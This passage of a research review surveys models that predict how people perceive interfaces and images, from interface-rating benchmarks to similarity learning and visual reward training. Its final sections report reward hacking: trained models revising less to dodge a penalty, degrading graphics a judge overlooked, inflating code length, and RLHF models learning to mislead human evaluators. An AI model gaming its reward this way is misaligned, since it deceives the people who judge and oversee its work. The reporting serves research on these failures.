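| Memorability | 5.81 | 5.51 | 0.59 | 62% |
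| Clarity | 6.14 | 6.00 | 0.21 | 55% |
| Trust | 6.34 | 6.42 | 0.10 | 62% |
| Intuitiveness | 6.26 | 6.71 | −0.02 | 58% |
| Ease of use | 6.21 | 6.89 | −0.05 | 47% |
| Comfort | 6.27 | 6.17 | −0.12 | 48% |
| Visual hierarchy | 6.23 | 6.37 | −0.14 | 61% |

Claude's average trust rating nearly matched the users' average, but it could barely tell which pages people trusted more. It rated the pages too low on interest but still got their order mostly right. The other two models' rankings were also most accurate for interest. Luera and colleagues suggest that ease of use is hard to predict because it depends on the user's experience with technology, which a screenshot doesn't show.

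The team also reports correlations of 0.69 to 0.73 with all nine qualities pooled. For GPT-4o and Llama, the pooled correlation is higher than the correlation for any single quality. A model can raise its pooled correlation by predicting that people give higher ratings for trust than for interest, which doesn't help a designer choose between two pages.

When the models compared two interfaces directly, Claude agreed with people on 60.0% of the pairs, GPT-4o on 59.6% and Llama on 53.0%. All three did little better than guessing on pairs that people rated nearly equally. On the pairs whose ratings differed most, Claude reached about 93% and GPT-4o about 90%, but Llama only about 60%. A designer could use the two better models to discard a clearly worse draft, but not to choose between two of similar quality.

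Some of the errors on close pairs may come from the human data. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.06, so the difference between two averages of 387 ratings has a standard error of 1.06 × √(2/387), or about 0.08. If two interfaces' averages differ by less than that, a new group of raters could easily rank them in the opposite order. The raters earned about 15 cents per interface, and all nine statements were favourable, so people who clicked "agree" each time may have raised the averages and made them more alike.

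### Simulating one user at a time

Averaging ratings also discards who gave each one. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how a particular person would answer a question about an interface. Each training example has a screenshot, a question with its possible answers, a short description of a real participant and that participant's answer.

The system first identifies which parts of the screen and the description matter for the question, without access to the participant's answer. GPT-5.5 then receives the answer and explains why it suits the participant better than each alternative. The team trains a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write that explanation followed by the answer. Finally, GPT-5.5 analyzes the smaller model's errors on separate examples and rewrites its prompt over 24 rounds, while a check rejects any prompt that reveals answers.

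One example shows a car's display with lane guidance on and a bend 700 metres ahead. The participant, a regular driver who sometimes used adaptive cruise control, answered that the driver should put their hands on the wheel. GPT-5.5's explanation was that nothing on the screen permitted hands-free driving, and that someone with his experience was unlikely to choose "not sure".

To predict an audience's answers, the system answers once for each of many descriptions of people and averages the probabilities. On the car questions, using more than about 64 simulated people helped little.

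The table shows how often different methods predicted a person's exact rating of a website's appearance, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Method | Exact rating predicted |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common rating | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt | 29.5% |
| Model trained on answers alone, with no description | 30.4% |
| PerceptUI with one generic description for everyone | 35.5% |
| PerceptUI with each participant's own description | 43.5% |

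PerceptUI's average error was 0.88 points, compared with 1.22 for GPT-5.5. In a second set, which covered trust and expected ease of use as well as beauty, PerceptUI predicted 56.3% of the ratings exactly, and the best plainly prompted model predicted 39.8%.

Training on GPT-5.5's explanations made the biggest difference. In a test on car displays, accuracy was 62.2% for the full system and 31.4% without that training. Accuracy fell to 52.2% without the participant's description and to 52.1% with someone else's, so the system was evidently using details about the person. However, the driver's description in the example above also mentioned a "neutral / noncommittal tendency", which is a habit in answering surveys. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing how someone uses a rating scale rather than how they see a screen.

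Accuracy on the car questions fell to 57.1% when both the people and the questions were new. Bougie and colleagues caution that the explanations aren't people's real reasons, and GPT-5.5 wrote the training explanations with access to the answers. The system works from still images, so it can't predict a user's frustration when a form loses their data on the third page.

### Learning from designers

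Other systems learn from professional designers instead of ordinary users. An early one is *UIClip* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which builds on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. UIClip learned from pairs of interfaces, many of them made by deliberately damaging one copy of a page. The paper reports that UIClip beat models that were often several orders of magnitude larger.

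Newer general models still judge interface design less accurately than UIClip. In tests by Bougie and colleagues, UIClip picked the better-designed of two screens 75.1% of the time and PerceptUI did so 79.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for GPT-5 and 53.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That version of UIClip was trained without human ratings. A version also trained on them scored 73.9%, so most of UIClip's accuracy seems to come from training on the artificial pairs.

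*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model that writes interfaces. A language model wrote code for a varied list of invented apps and pages, and the team rendered the code as screenshots. UIClip filtered out the obviously bad ones so that designers could spend their time on subtler problems. The team used the designers' feedback to train the code-writing model further. Designers never see the designs that UIClip rejects, so they can't correct it when it rejects an unusual design that people would have liked.

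### Scoring a page and finding what is wrong with it

*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that score pages like designers can also find and repair flaws. Professional interface designers helped develop the benchmark, which uses 1,395 web pages. Three designers rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as colour, typography and layout. The team recruited 51 designers but dropped seven who had given the same extreme score every time.

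Of the 12 models tested, the seven strongest, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3, agreed moderately with the designers, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.57. The designers agreed only modestly with each other, at 0.368 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average of three designers' ratings had a reliability of 0.637, so even a model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of designers in general would be expected to reach a correlation of only about √0.637, or 0.80.

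The diagnosis test uses 660 damaged versions of pages, with faults in typography, layout, spacing, colour or consistency of style. Given the original and the damaged version, a model had to identify the damaged one, name every category of fault and mark every affected area, without false alarms. Claude Opus 5 did best. It identified the damaged version about 91% of the time, but met all these requirements in only 24.7% of cases, compared with 19.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.9% for Grok 4.6.

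Models can also give a sensible overall score without reacting to a particular flaw. Qwen3.7-Plus gave the damaged pages the same overall score as the originals in 83.5% of cases, and Qwen3.8-Max did so in 86.4%, so a designer who relied on either score would usually get no warning of such a fault. The designers didn't rate the damaged pages, and their scores might not have fallen much either, because some of the damage was mild.

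### Why a repair doesn't show that the model saw the flaw

In the repair test, a model received the damaged page's screenshot and code, along with its own diagnosis, and wrote a correction. A program then checked whether the faults were gone and the rest of the page was intact. Claude Opus 5 repaired 75.6% of the pages, three times as many as it had fully diagnosed. Grok 4.6 repaired 70.0%.

Deng and colleagues measured how closely diagnosis and repair went together. For this purpose, they counted a diagnosis as correct if the model identified the damaged version and named the right categories, even if it marked the wrong areas. If p_J is the share of pages diagnosed correctly, p_R the share repaired and p_JR the share where both happened, then

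φ = (p_JR − p_J·p_R) / √(p_J(1 − p_J)·p_R(1 − p_R)).

Suppose a model diagnoses 40% of the pages correctly and repairs 60%. If diagnosis and repair were unrelated, it would do both on 24% of the pages, and φ would be 0. If it does both on 32%, φ is 0.08/0.24, or about 0.33. In that case, the model repairs 28% of all pages after a wrong diagnosis and fails to repair 8% after a correct one.

Among the seven strongest models, the correlation (φ) between correct diagnosis and successful repair ranged from 0.07 for Qwen3.7-Plus to 0.44 for Kimi-K3, with Claude Opus 5 at 0.32. The models were therefore more likely to succeed at a repair when their diagnosis was correct, but they often got only one of the two right.

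A flaw can be visible in the code. If one heading has a different font size from all the others, a model can correct the number without looking at the page. Without screenshots, Qwen3.7-Plus's repair rate fell only from 34.2% to 33.2%, and Kimi-K3's from 57.3% to 53.8%. Qwen3.8-Max depended more on the screenshots, and its rate fell from 54.7% to 25.3%.

Having Kimi-K3's diagnosis available raised the repair rate by 17.2 percentage points when the diagnosis was correct and lowered it by 17.5 points when it was wrong.

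### Failing an answer for one wrong fact

A model that misreads the total on a checkout page shouldn't get a good score for describing the colours correctly. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, designed a scoring method with this in mind. For each of 1,038 images, they listed about four essential facts and six details that models often get wrong. A model describes the image, and a judge model checks the description against the list. The score is

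S = G × (details right / all details),

where G is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 otherwise. A description with three of four essential facts and all six details right would score 90% on an ordinary average, but here it scores 0.

The rule requires all four essential facts to be right, so a model that gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass on only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the images. The best of the 25 models, Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 70.1% overall. Interface screenshots were among the hardest images, and no model scored above 62.6% on them.

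The scores had a correlation of 0.916 with people's preferences between models in an online comparison, but this covered only five models. A model chose the essential facts, with some human refinement, from descriptions that other models had written and people had checked. The method therefore measures whether a model reads a screen accurately, and the list may include facts that most viewers overlook. A developer could apply a similar rule before asking a model for ratings, and ignore its opinion of any page whose prices or buttons it has misread.

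### From an average rating to what people perceive

An average rating of 5 out of 7 might mean that everyone gave a 5, or that half gave a 3 and half a 7. In the second case, the page has a serious problem for half its users that the average doesn't show. A model that predicts the spread of ratings, as PerceptUI does, is more useful for finding such problems than one that predicts only the average.

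Designers' ratings can depend on details that few shoppers would notice. For example, the guidelines behind AUV-Bench rule out gaps of 14 or 15 pixels because they don't fit a regular grid. None of these studies had designers and ordinary users rate the same pages, so a model's agreement with one group is weak evidence that it would agree with the other.

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.591 between GPT-5.5 and the majority of human annotators, compared with 0.724 among expert annotators. An earlier judge model, GPT-5.4, was too generous, with a false positive rate of 43%.

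People's ratings may not match their own choices. In the *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, eight experts both scored images and compared them directly, and the rankings from their scores matched their direct comparisons poorly. This weakens Luera and colleagues' results on pairs of interfaces, because they never showed participants two interfaces side by side and instead assumed that people preferred the one with the higher average rating.

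Users' opinions of an interface can also differ from their behaviour. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026) cites a review of many studies, which found generally weak links between subjective and objective measures of usability. It also cites research on people's tendency to assume that a beautiful interface is easy to use. When people rate ease of use from a screenshot, they may partly be rating beauty.

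In *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) judged designs by users' behaviour. They collected 300 pairs of designs from A/B tests, in which companies show two versions to different groups of users. The winner is the version that led more users to take an action, whatever they thought of it.

General models do poorly on these pairs. Bougie and colleagues report that GPT-5 chose the winning image 89.8% of the time when that image came second but only 33.9% when it came first, so the model was mostly choosing the second image. It was right in both orders for 31.1% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

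PerceptUI did better, choosing the winner 62.1% of the time when the winner came first and 86.4% when it came second. The team reports that PerceptUI was right in both orders on 44.3% of the pairs. But the first two rates imply that it was right in both orders on at least 62.1 + 86.4 − 100 = 48.5%, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

A version of an interface with a dark pattern could win an A/B test because people missed the option to decline. So even if a model predicted the winner of every A/B test, that wouldn't show it can predict what people notice.

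## Training on people's judgements of which images look alike

The oldest way to build a perception model, a model trained to predict human perceptual judgements, is to train it on people's answers to simple questions, such as which of two pictures looks more like a third. These questions are much narrower than rating a whole page, and people can answer them in a few seconds without knowing anything about design. Researchers collect thousands or millions of answers and adjust a neural network until its answers mostly match.

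### Two tasks

In the two-choice task, a person sees a reference image and two others, and picks whichever of the two looks closer to the reference. In the odd-one-out task, they see three images and pick the one that differs most from the rest. This also identifies the most similar pair, since someone who picks the teapot from images of a cat, a dog and a teapot has judged the cat and the dog to be most alike.

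Neither task needs a rating scale, so it doesn't matter that one person's 7 out of 10 is another person's 5. But both leave open what "similar" means. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a red circle, which could be more like a red square or more like a blue circle. People can judge by colour or by shape, and the data record only their choice, not the reason for it.

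### From choices to a loss

A network turns each image into a feature vector, which is a long list of numbers. If f(x) and f(y) are the vectors for images x and y, a simple measure of how different they are is

d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖,

the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Training should make this distance small for images that people find alike. Let r be the reference, c the image the person chose and u the one they rejected. A ranking loss penalises the network for putting them in the wrong order:

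L = max(0, m + d(r, c) − d(r, u)).

The margin m is how much closer the chosen image has to be than the rejected one. Suppose m is 0.05, and the network puts the chosen image at a distance of 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.25. The loss is 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.10, so training pulls the chosen image closer and pushes the other away. If the distances were 0.20 and 0.30, the loss would be 0 and nothing would change.

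Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed margin, which treats a near tie like an obvious choice. They got better results from a small extra network that converts the two distances into the probability that a person picks each image. When two people disagreed about a triplet, the network's training target was 0.5.

For the odd-one-out task, the network gives each pair of images a similarity S, usually by multiplying their vectors together number by number and adding up the results. The probability that a person puts a and b together, leaving c out, is

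p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)].

This formula, called a softmax, turns any three similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is −ln p for the pair that the person put together.

Take an invented triplet of a green lizard, a leaf and a fish. A person removes the leaf, because the other two are animals. The network initially finds the lizard and the leaf most similar, perhaps because both are green:

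| Pair | Similarity before training | Probability | Similarity after training | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and leaf | 2.0 | 66.5% | 1.0 | 17.1% |
| Lizard and fish (the person's pair) | 1.0 | 24.5% | 2.5 | 76.6% |
| Leaf and fish | 0.0 | 9.0% | 0.0 | 6.3% |

The loss falls from −ln 0.245 = 1.41 to −ln 0.766 = 0.27. The gradient of the loss gives the size of the first change to each similarity. The similarity of the pair the person chose rises in proportion to 1 − 0.245 = 0.755. The other two fall in proportion to their own probabilities, 0.665 and 0.090, so the pair the network wrongly favoured falls more.

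### LPIPS and DreamSim

Zhang and colleagues used the two-choice task to build LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure of how different two images look. Their dataset, BAPPS, has about 484,000 judgements of patches 64 pixels wide. Some patches had noise, blur, shifts or compression, and others came from software that sharpens or colours pictures. The team chose small patches so that people would judge features like texture and blur rather than what the picture showed.

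LPIPS compares two patches at several layers of an existing network:

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers l of the average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (y_l − y₀_l)‖².

Here y_l and y₀_l are the two patches' features at one position in layer l, rescaled to the same length. The list w_l holds one weight per feature, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. In the simplest version, training sets only these weights and leaves the network unchanged. For the network VGG, that means learning 1,472 weights.

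People don't always agree about such patches. If a share p of people choose one patch, two people picked at random will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when four out of five choose the same one. Across BAPPS, this probability averaged 73.9%. Comparing pixels directly matched people's choices 63.2% of the time, and three networks trained only to classify objects matched them 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. Learning the weights raised the networks' scores to between 69.2% and 70.0%, so most of the improvement over pixels came from features that the networks already had.

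The three fully retrained networks came close to the human score on the kinds of distortion used in training, but on pictures from real image-processing software, all three did slightly worse than the versions with only new weights.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether people's choices reflected perception or a decision to go by one feature. They ran a second test with right and wrong answers, in which people saw two patches for a second each and said whether they were the same. Methods that predicted the original choices well also predicted which patches people would confuse, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.928.

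Small patches can't show how people compare whole pictures. For *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues used image generators to make pictures that differ in things like pose, perspective, foreground colour and the number of items, then had people do the two-choice task on them. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets, according to *DiffSim* (2024). An MIT thesis on the work, *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, reports that the trained measure relies heavily on foreground objects and what a picture shows, but also responds to colour and layout. The measure also works on real photographs.

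The *DreamSim* team wanted judgements that were "nearly automatic and shared by all observers", according to the paper's abstract. Such judgements make the data cleaner, but a model trained on cases where everyone agrees has little chance to learn where people differ.

### THINGS and the cost of fitting people too closely

The largest of these datasets, THINGS, uses the odd-one-out task and has 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. These photographs can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the responses cover less than half a percent of them. A model has to predict the rest from the features of the images.

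One way to train on these judgements is to keep a network's features and change only how much each one counts. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) proposed learning a weight for each feature so that the network's similarities fit people's. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues learned a matrix that can also mix features. They tried it on several networks, including CLIP, the network behind UIClip.

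Fitting the matrix to THINGS with little else to constrain it made the network match people better but damaged it for other uses. The team's remedy, gLocal, adds a second loss that keeps each image near its old neighbours:

L = (1 − α)·L_human + α·L_neighbours + a penalty on large changes.

L_human is the odd-one-out loss, and α sets the balance between the two. These are the results for a large CLIP model:

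| | Original | Fitted to people only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human odd-one-out choices matched | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Average accuracy on new categories, five examples each | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |

The damage occurs because THINGS triplets are random. They usually contain three unrelated objects, which people mostly sort by broad categories such as animals or food. The data rarely show how two breeds of dog differ, so a matrix fitted only to these data can discard that information without penalty. After the plain fit, only 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbour, compared with 76.3% under gLocal. The plain fit would work badly for a designer comparing two similar layouts, even though it matches people's choices slightly better.

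Training on deliberately wrong choices either changed nothing or made the network worse, which suggests that the human answers caused the improvement. However, gLocal didn't consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labeled photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that those networks lack some of the concepts people use, which reweighting can't add.

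### Training on the parts of a picture people use

A similarity judgement doesn't show which part of a picture led to it. The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a different kind of data: maps of the parts of a photograph that people marked as important for recognising the object. It trains a network to name the object correctly and to rely on the same parts, roughly by minimising

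L = L_label + λ·(difference between the network's map and people's map),

where λ sets how much the maps count. The maps come from people's judgements about what matters, so they may differ from records of eye movements like those behind the chart-gaze model described earlier.

*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods on a task in which a program had to identify which of 200 pictures a person had seen, using electrode recordings of their brain activity. Each picture had been shown for a tenth of a second. Using networks trained on DreamSim's data raised accuracy by up to 21 percentage points. Networks trained with gLocal or the harmonizer did about as well as the original networks.

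The team's explanation is that the DreamSim judgements capture what people take in at a glance, while the other two datasets reflect longer looking. If so, how long people looked at the images when making the training judgements matters to a designer who wants to know how a slide will strike a hurried audience. The explanation is only plausible, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

### AligNet

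Collecting human judgements is slow, and 1,854 photographs are few for machine learning. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), from a team led by Google DeepMind, describes a way to use a model to greatly extend the human data. The method, AligNet, has three steps.

The first is to train a small adapter on human answers. The team took SigLIP, an existing image-and-text model, and learned a matrix W and a list of offsets b that change each feature vector x into Wx + b. With 1,152 features, the adapter has about 1.3 million parameters, compared with roughly 400 million in SigLIP. The training targets were probabilities estimated by a statistical model of the THINGS responses, so the adapter also learned which triplets people find hard. SigLIP's agreement with people's choices rose from 44.24% to 61.7%.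 The team estimates that no model could exceed 66.67%, because people disagree with each other.

The team then used SigLIP with its adapter as a teacher. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew 10 million triplets, typically with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each of the three pairs in a triplet.

Finally, the team trained other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. If the teacher gives 70%, 20% and 10%, a student that gives 98%, 1% and 1% has the same top choice, but the training still penalises it because 98% is too high. Another penalty keeps the student's settings close to their starting values, for much the same reason as in gLocal.

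To test the students on fresh human answers, the team had 473 people do the odd-one-out task on ImageNet photographs. This dataset, called Levels, separates three kinds of triplet. Random guessing would score 33.3% on each:

| Kind of triplet | Students before | Students after | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
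| Three images from one category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The biggest gains were on broad categories, where some networks had started barely above chance. One network provided a real example similar to the invented lizard. It had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, and training moved them towards other animals. A model can score above the human figure because each person sometimes departs from the common view, while a model that has learned that view can match the majority more often than a typical member of the group does.

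The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. This is useful to a designer because hesitation is a sign that viewers may disagree. The students also improved at ordinary vision tasks. When they learned categories from a single example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons.

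On Levels, two general vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better networks before training, or slightly better, but worse than the students. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

The 10 million labels contain no new human answers, so if the teacher misjudges how people see something, the students learn its mistake. In the Levels results, the teacher's judgements carried over well from 1,854 objects to ImageNet's much wider range, but they might not carry over to charts or web pages, which look very different from photographs of objects.

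Muttenthaler and colleagues also want future work to learn from people "without imitating human imperfections", but a model meant to predict people's misreadings has to reproduce those imperfections.

### Better classifiers can match people less well

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for recognising objects also tended to predict similarity judgements better. This suggested that the predictions might keep improving as networks did. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a 2022 study in which more accurate classifiers could be worse at predicting the choices in BAPPS.

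Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, looked for the causes in vision transformers, the patch-based networks behind most current image encoders. They used TID2013, an older dataset in which people had rated the quality of distorted copies of 25 pictures, with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They measured the distance between a network's outputs for each distorted copy and its original, and compared these distances with the ratings.

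Larger networks matched people's judgements less well, and so did networks trained more times on each image. Using ten times as many different images made little difference when the total number of times images were shown stayed the same. Randomly altering the training images also reduced the match, as did regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Both are standard ways of making networks more reliable.

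A likely reason is that a classifier should give the same answer for a sharp photo of a dog and a blurred one. The better it does this, the less its output changes with blur that a person sees at once. The study used only each network's final output, whereas LPIPS draws on several layers, and earlier layers may keep more information about the blur. Large networks may therefore still be able to predict how people see distortion, but the newest encoder isn't necessarily the best starting point.

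### Coarse and fine similarity

A network can match people's judgements on broad categories but not on small visual differences, or the reverse. Results on Levels suggest this, since before training some networks were nearly perfect at spotting an image from a different category, but none scored above 57.4% on broad triplets.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked 377 people to work out what individual features inside six vision transformers respond to. In one task, people clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected a feature to be active. The more closely a network matched people's coarse judgements in THINGS, the more easily people could locate its features (a correlation of 0.84). A network's match with the finer judgements in NIGHTS was not significantly correlated with how easily people could locate its features (−0.41).

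With only six networks, even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach significance, and the study was about understanding features rather than similarity itself. Still, the result is a good reason to report the two scores separately. *MAME*, which searches for altered images that people can't tell from the originals, also found that models resembled people in high-level features but differed from them in low-level visual processing. A designer who asks whether two shades of grey will look the same needs a model that resembles people in low-level processing, and a high score on THINGS is almost no evidence of that.

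### One person's judgements

All of these models learn from pooled answers. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, tested how well one of them, DreamSim, predicts one person's judgements. Eight people each arranged the same 100 pictures inside a circle, putting similar ones close together. The correlation between DreamSim's similarities and a person's arrangement averaged only 0.245.

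The team then personalised DreamSim by learning one weight for each of its 1,792 features. For person k, the similarity of images i and j became

S_k(i, j) = cos(w_k ⊙ e_i, w_k ⊙ e_j),

where e_i and e_j are DreamSim's feature vectors, w_k is the person's list of weights, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The team learned the weights from 80 pictures and tested them on the other 20. The average correlation rose to 0.314, with a gain for all eight people.

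The match is still modest. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, since a person who repeated the task would probably arrange the images differently. But the improvement shows that the eight differed in ways that a general model misses.

In the second part of the study, each person had a brain encoder, a model that predicts their brain activity when they look at a picture. Training the encoders on the general DreamSim raised their average match with people's arrangements from 0.192 to 0.287, and training them on the personalised versions raised it to 0.377. After personalised training, people who arranged the pictures similarly also tended to have similar encoders (a correlation of 0.508), but general training produced no such relationship (−0.099).

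Eight people are too few to show how much perception varies in the population. A prediction of the common view may be enough for a public web page, but it is a poor guide to what one client will see. Like an average interface rating, it can also hide a minority who see something else.

### What similarity data cannot teach

Knowing that two images look alike is not enough to know what a viewer will conclude from either of them. Suppose someone compares three line charts. The first shows a falling line on a normal axis. The second shows the same falling line, but its axis is upside down, so the quantity is rising. The third shows the second chart's data on a normal axis, so the line rises.

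Most people would probably pick the third chart as the odd one out, because the first two differ only in the small numbers along the axis. A similarity model that gave the same answer would be right about how the charts look, but the first two show opposite trends, and the two that show the same data look different. The answer doesn't indicate that the second chart is misleading, or that a hurried reader will think its quantity is falling. Collecting more answers of this kind wouldn't help, because nobody asked the participants what the charts meant.

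A distance also has no direction, so a designer can use it to measure how different two drawings of the Ebbinghaus figure look, but not to find out which of the two circles in one drawing looks bigger. Models of chart reading and of interface ratings are at least trained on answers about a value or an opinion.

Similarity models suit questions about resemblance, such as whether a copied login page will pass for the original, whether two characters look the same in a given font, or whether users will notice a redesign. A developer would still need people's judgements of pages and letters, because nearly all the data described here come from photographs and generated pictures.

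## Rewarding a model for how people react

A model that makes pages or charts can also be trained using predictions of how people will see them. What it learns depends on what the training rewards. If the training rewards people's approval, which is the obvious choice, the model can earn that reward without giving anyone an accurate understanding of the content.

### Filter, critic and reward

The simplest method is to filter the training data. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes one such filter. A model wrote four versions of each web page, software clicked through them in a browser, and a judge model then scored them. Further training on the versions that passed raised the model's score on an in-house human evaluation from 78 to 84. A filter like this can only choose among pages the model already writes.

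A critic instead returns comments, which the model uses to revise its work. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to comment on rendered pages. They then trained the code-writing model to work without the critic, but this achieved only 25% of the improvement gained with the critic.

Reinforcement learning uses the prediction of how people will react as a reward. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This gives the model the most freedom both to improve and to exploit flaws in the scoring.

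### How ReLook works

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM as both critic and reward to train two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write web pages. Software opens each page in a browser and takes three screenshots about a second apart to capture animations. The VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scores the screenshots together with the request and the code. It also comments on faults, and the small model can then revise the page.

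The reward for an answer is

R = V × L.

V is the visual score, from 0 to 1, but it is 0 if any screenshot is invalid, for example because the page failed to render. L is 1 for answers of up to 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and falls steadily to 0 at 14,000. A 13,000-token answer with a visual score of 0.8 therefore gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

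The zero rule matters because the judge also reads the code and might otherwise give points to code that looks sensible but displays nothing. During training, the share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80%.

Some revisions were worse than the page they replaced. The team first penalized this, but the model avoided the penalty by revising less often. They then accepted a revision only if it scored higher than the best version so far.

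The table shows how each part affected Qwen2.5-7B's score out of 100 on 300 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned these scores, so the gains don't come only from learning to score well with the judge used in training.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.59 |
| Visual reward | 24.89 |
| Visual reward and zero rule | 25.84 |
| Both, accepting only better revisions | 27.88 |

GPT-4o scored 33.25 on the same tasks. Without the critic, the trained model scored 25.44, achieving about 60% of the full gain, and took 18 seconds per task instead of 123.

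Five people also ran pages from the trained and untrained models for 100 tasks, without knowing which model had made which page. By majority vote, they judged the trained model's page better on 50 tasks, as good on 30 and worse on 20. They evidently preferred the trained model's pages, but nobody tested what they understood from them.

### What later models found to exploit

In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied a similar reward to websites with several pages. A site that fails to build scores zero. Any other site gets up to 5 points for how it looks, 0.1 for running without errors and 0.1 for putting the model's reasoning in the right format. Reinforcement learning raised the share of sites that rendered from 30.69% to 95.89%, but the share that passed checks such as clicking buttons and submitting forms rose only from 20.08% to 29.21%. Increasing the reward for running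 without errors generally didn't help, perhaps because a page can avoid errors by doing very little.

GPT-4o gave the visual scores in both training and testing, so the reported gain in appearance is weaker evidence than ReLook's. The reward did correlate with three developers' ratings of 101 sites (0.762), but such a correlation can weaken once a model has been trained to raise the score.

A model trained on a judge's scores can get worse in ways the judge overlooks, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model mainly on browser games, which an AI agent played for up to eight turns before judge models scored them. With that reward alone, the games' function score rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but their appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The judge tended to overlook plainer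 graphics when a game worked better, so the model simplified the graphics.

The team then deducted points when a game looked clearly worse than a reference screenshot from GPT-5.5's version, which brought the appearance score back to 82.3. Giving more of the reward to the code behind successful actions raised the appearance score to 87.5 and the function score to 63.2.

The Qwen Team found that models trained with judges that saw only code and fixed screenshots learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Training with a judge that saw the page in use avoided this.

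Fixed rules can also miss flaws that people would notice. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) also uses a VLM to score a chart's clarity, because rules that compare its text and colours with the original can give full marks to a chart with overlapping text. *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with visual feedback raised chart readability from 3.12 to 4.10 out of 5, although a readable chart can still be misleading.

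### Training on approval

Replacing the judge model with people doesn't remove the danger. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then trains a language model to score well on it.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests. This stood in for human approval, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with about two simple tests of their own.

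The team then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training had barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often. The table shows how often people approved work that was wrong:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
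| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rises usually quoted, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are percentage points from the first and last rows.

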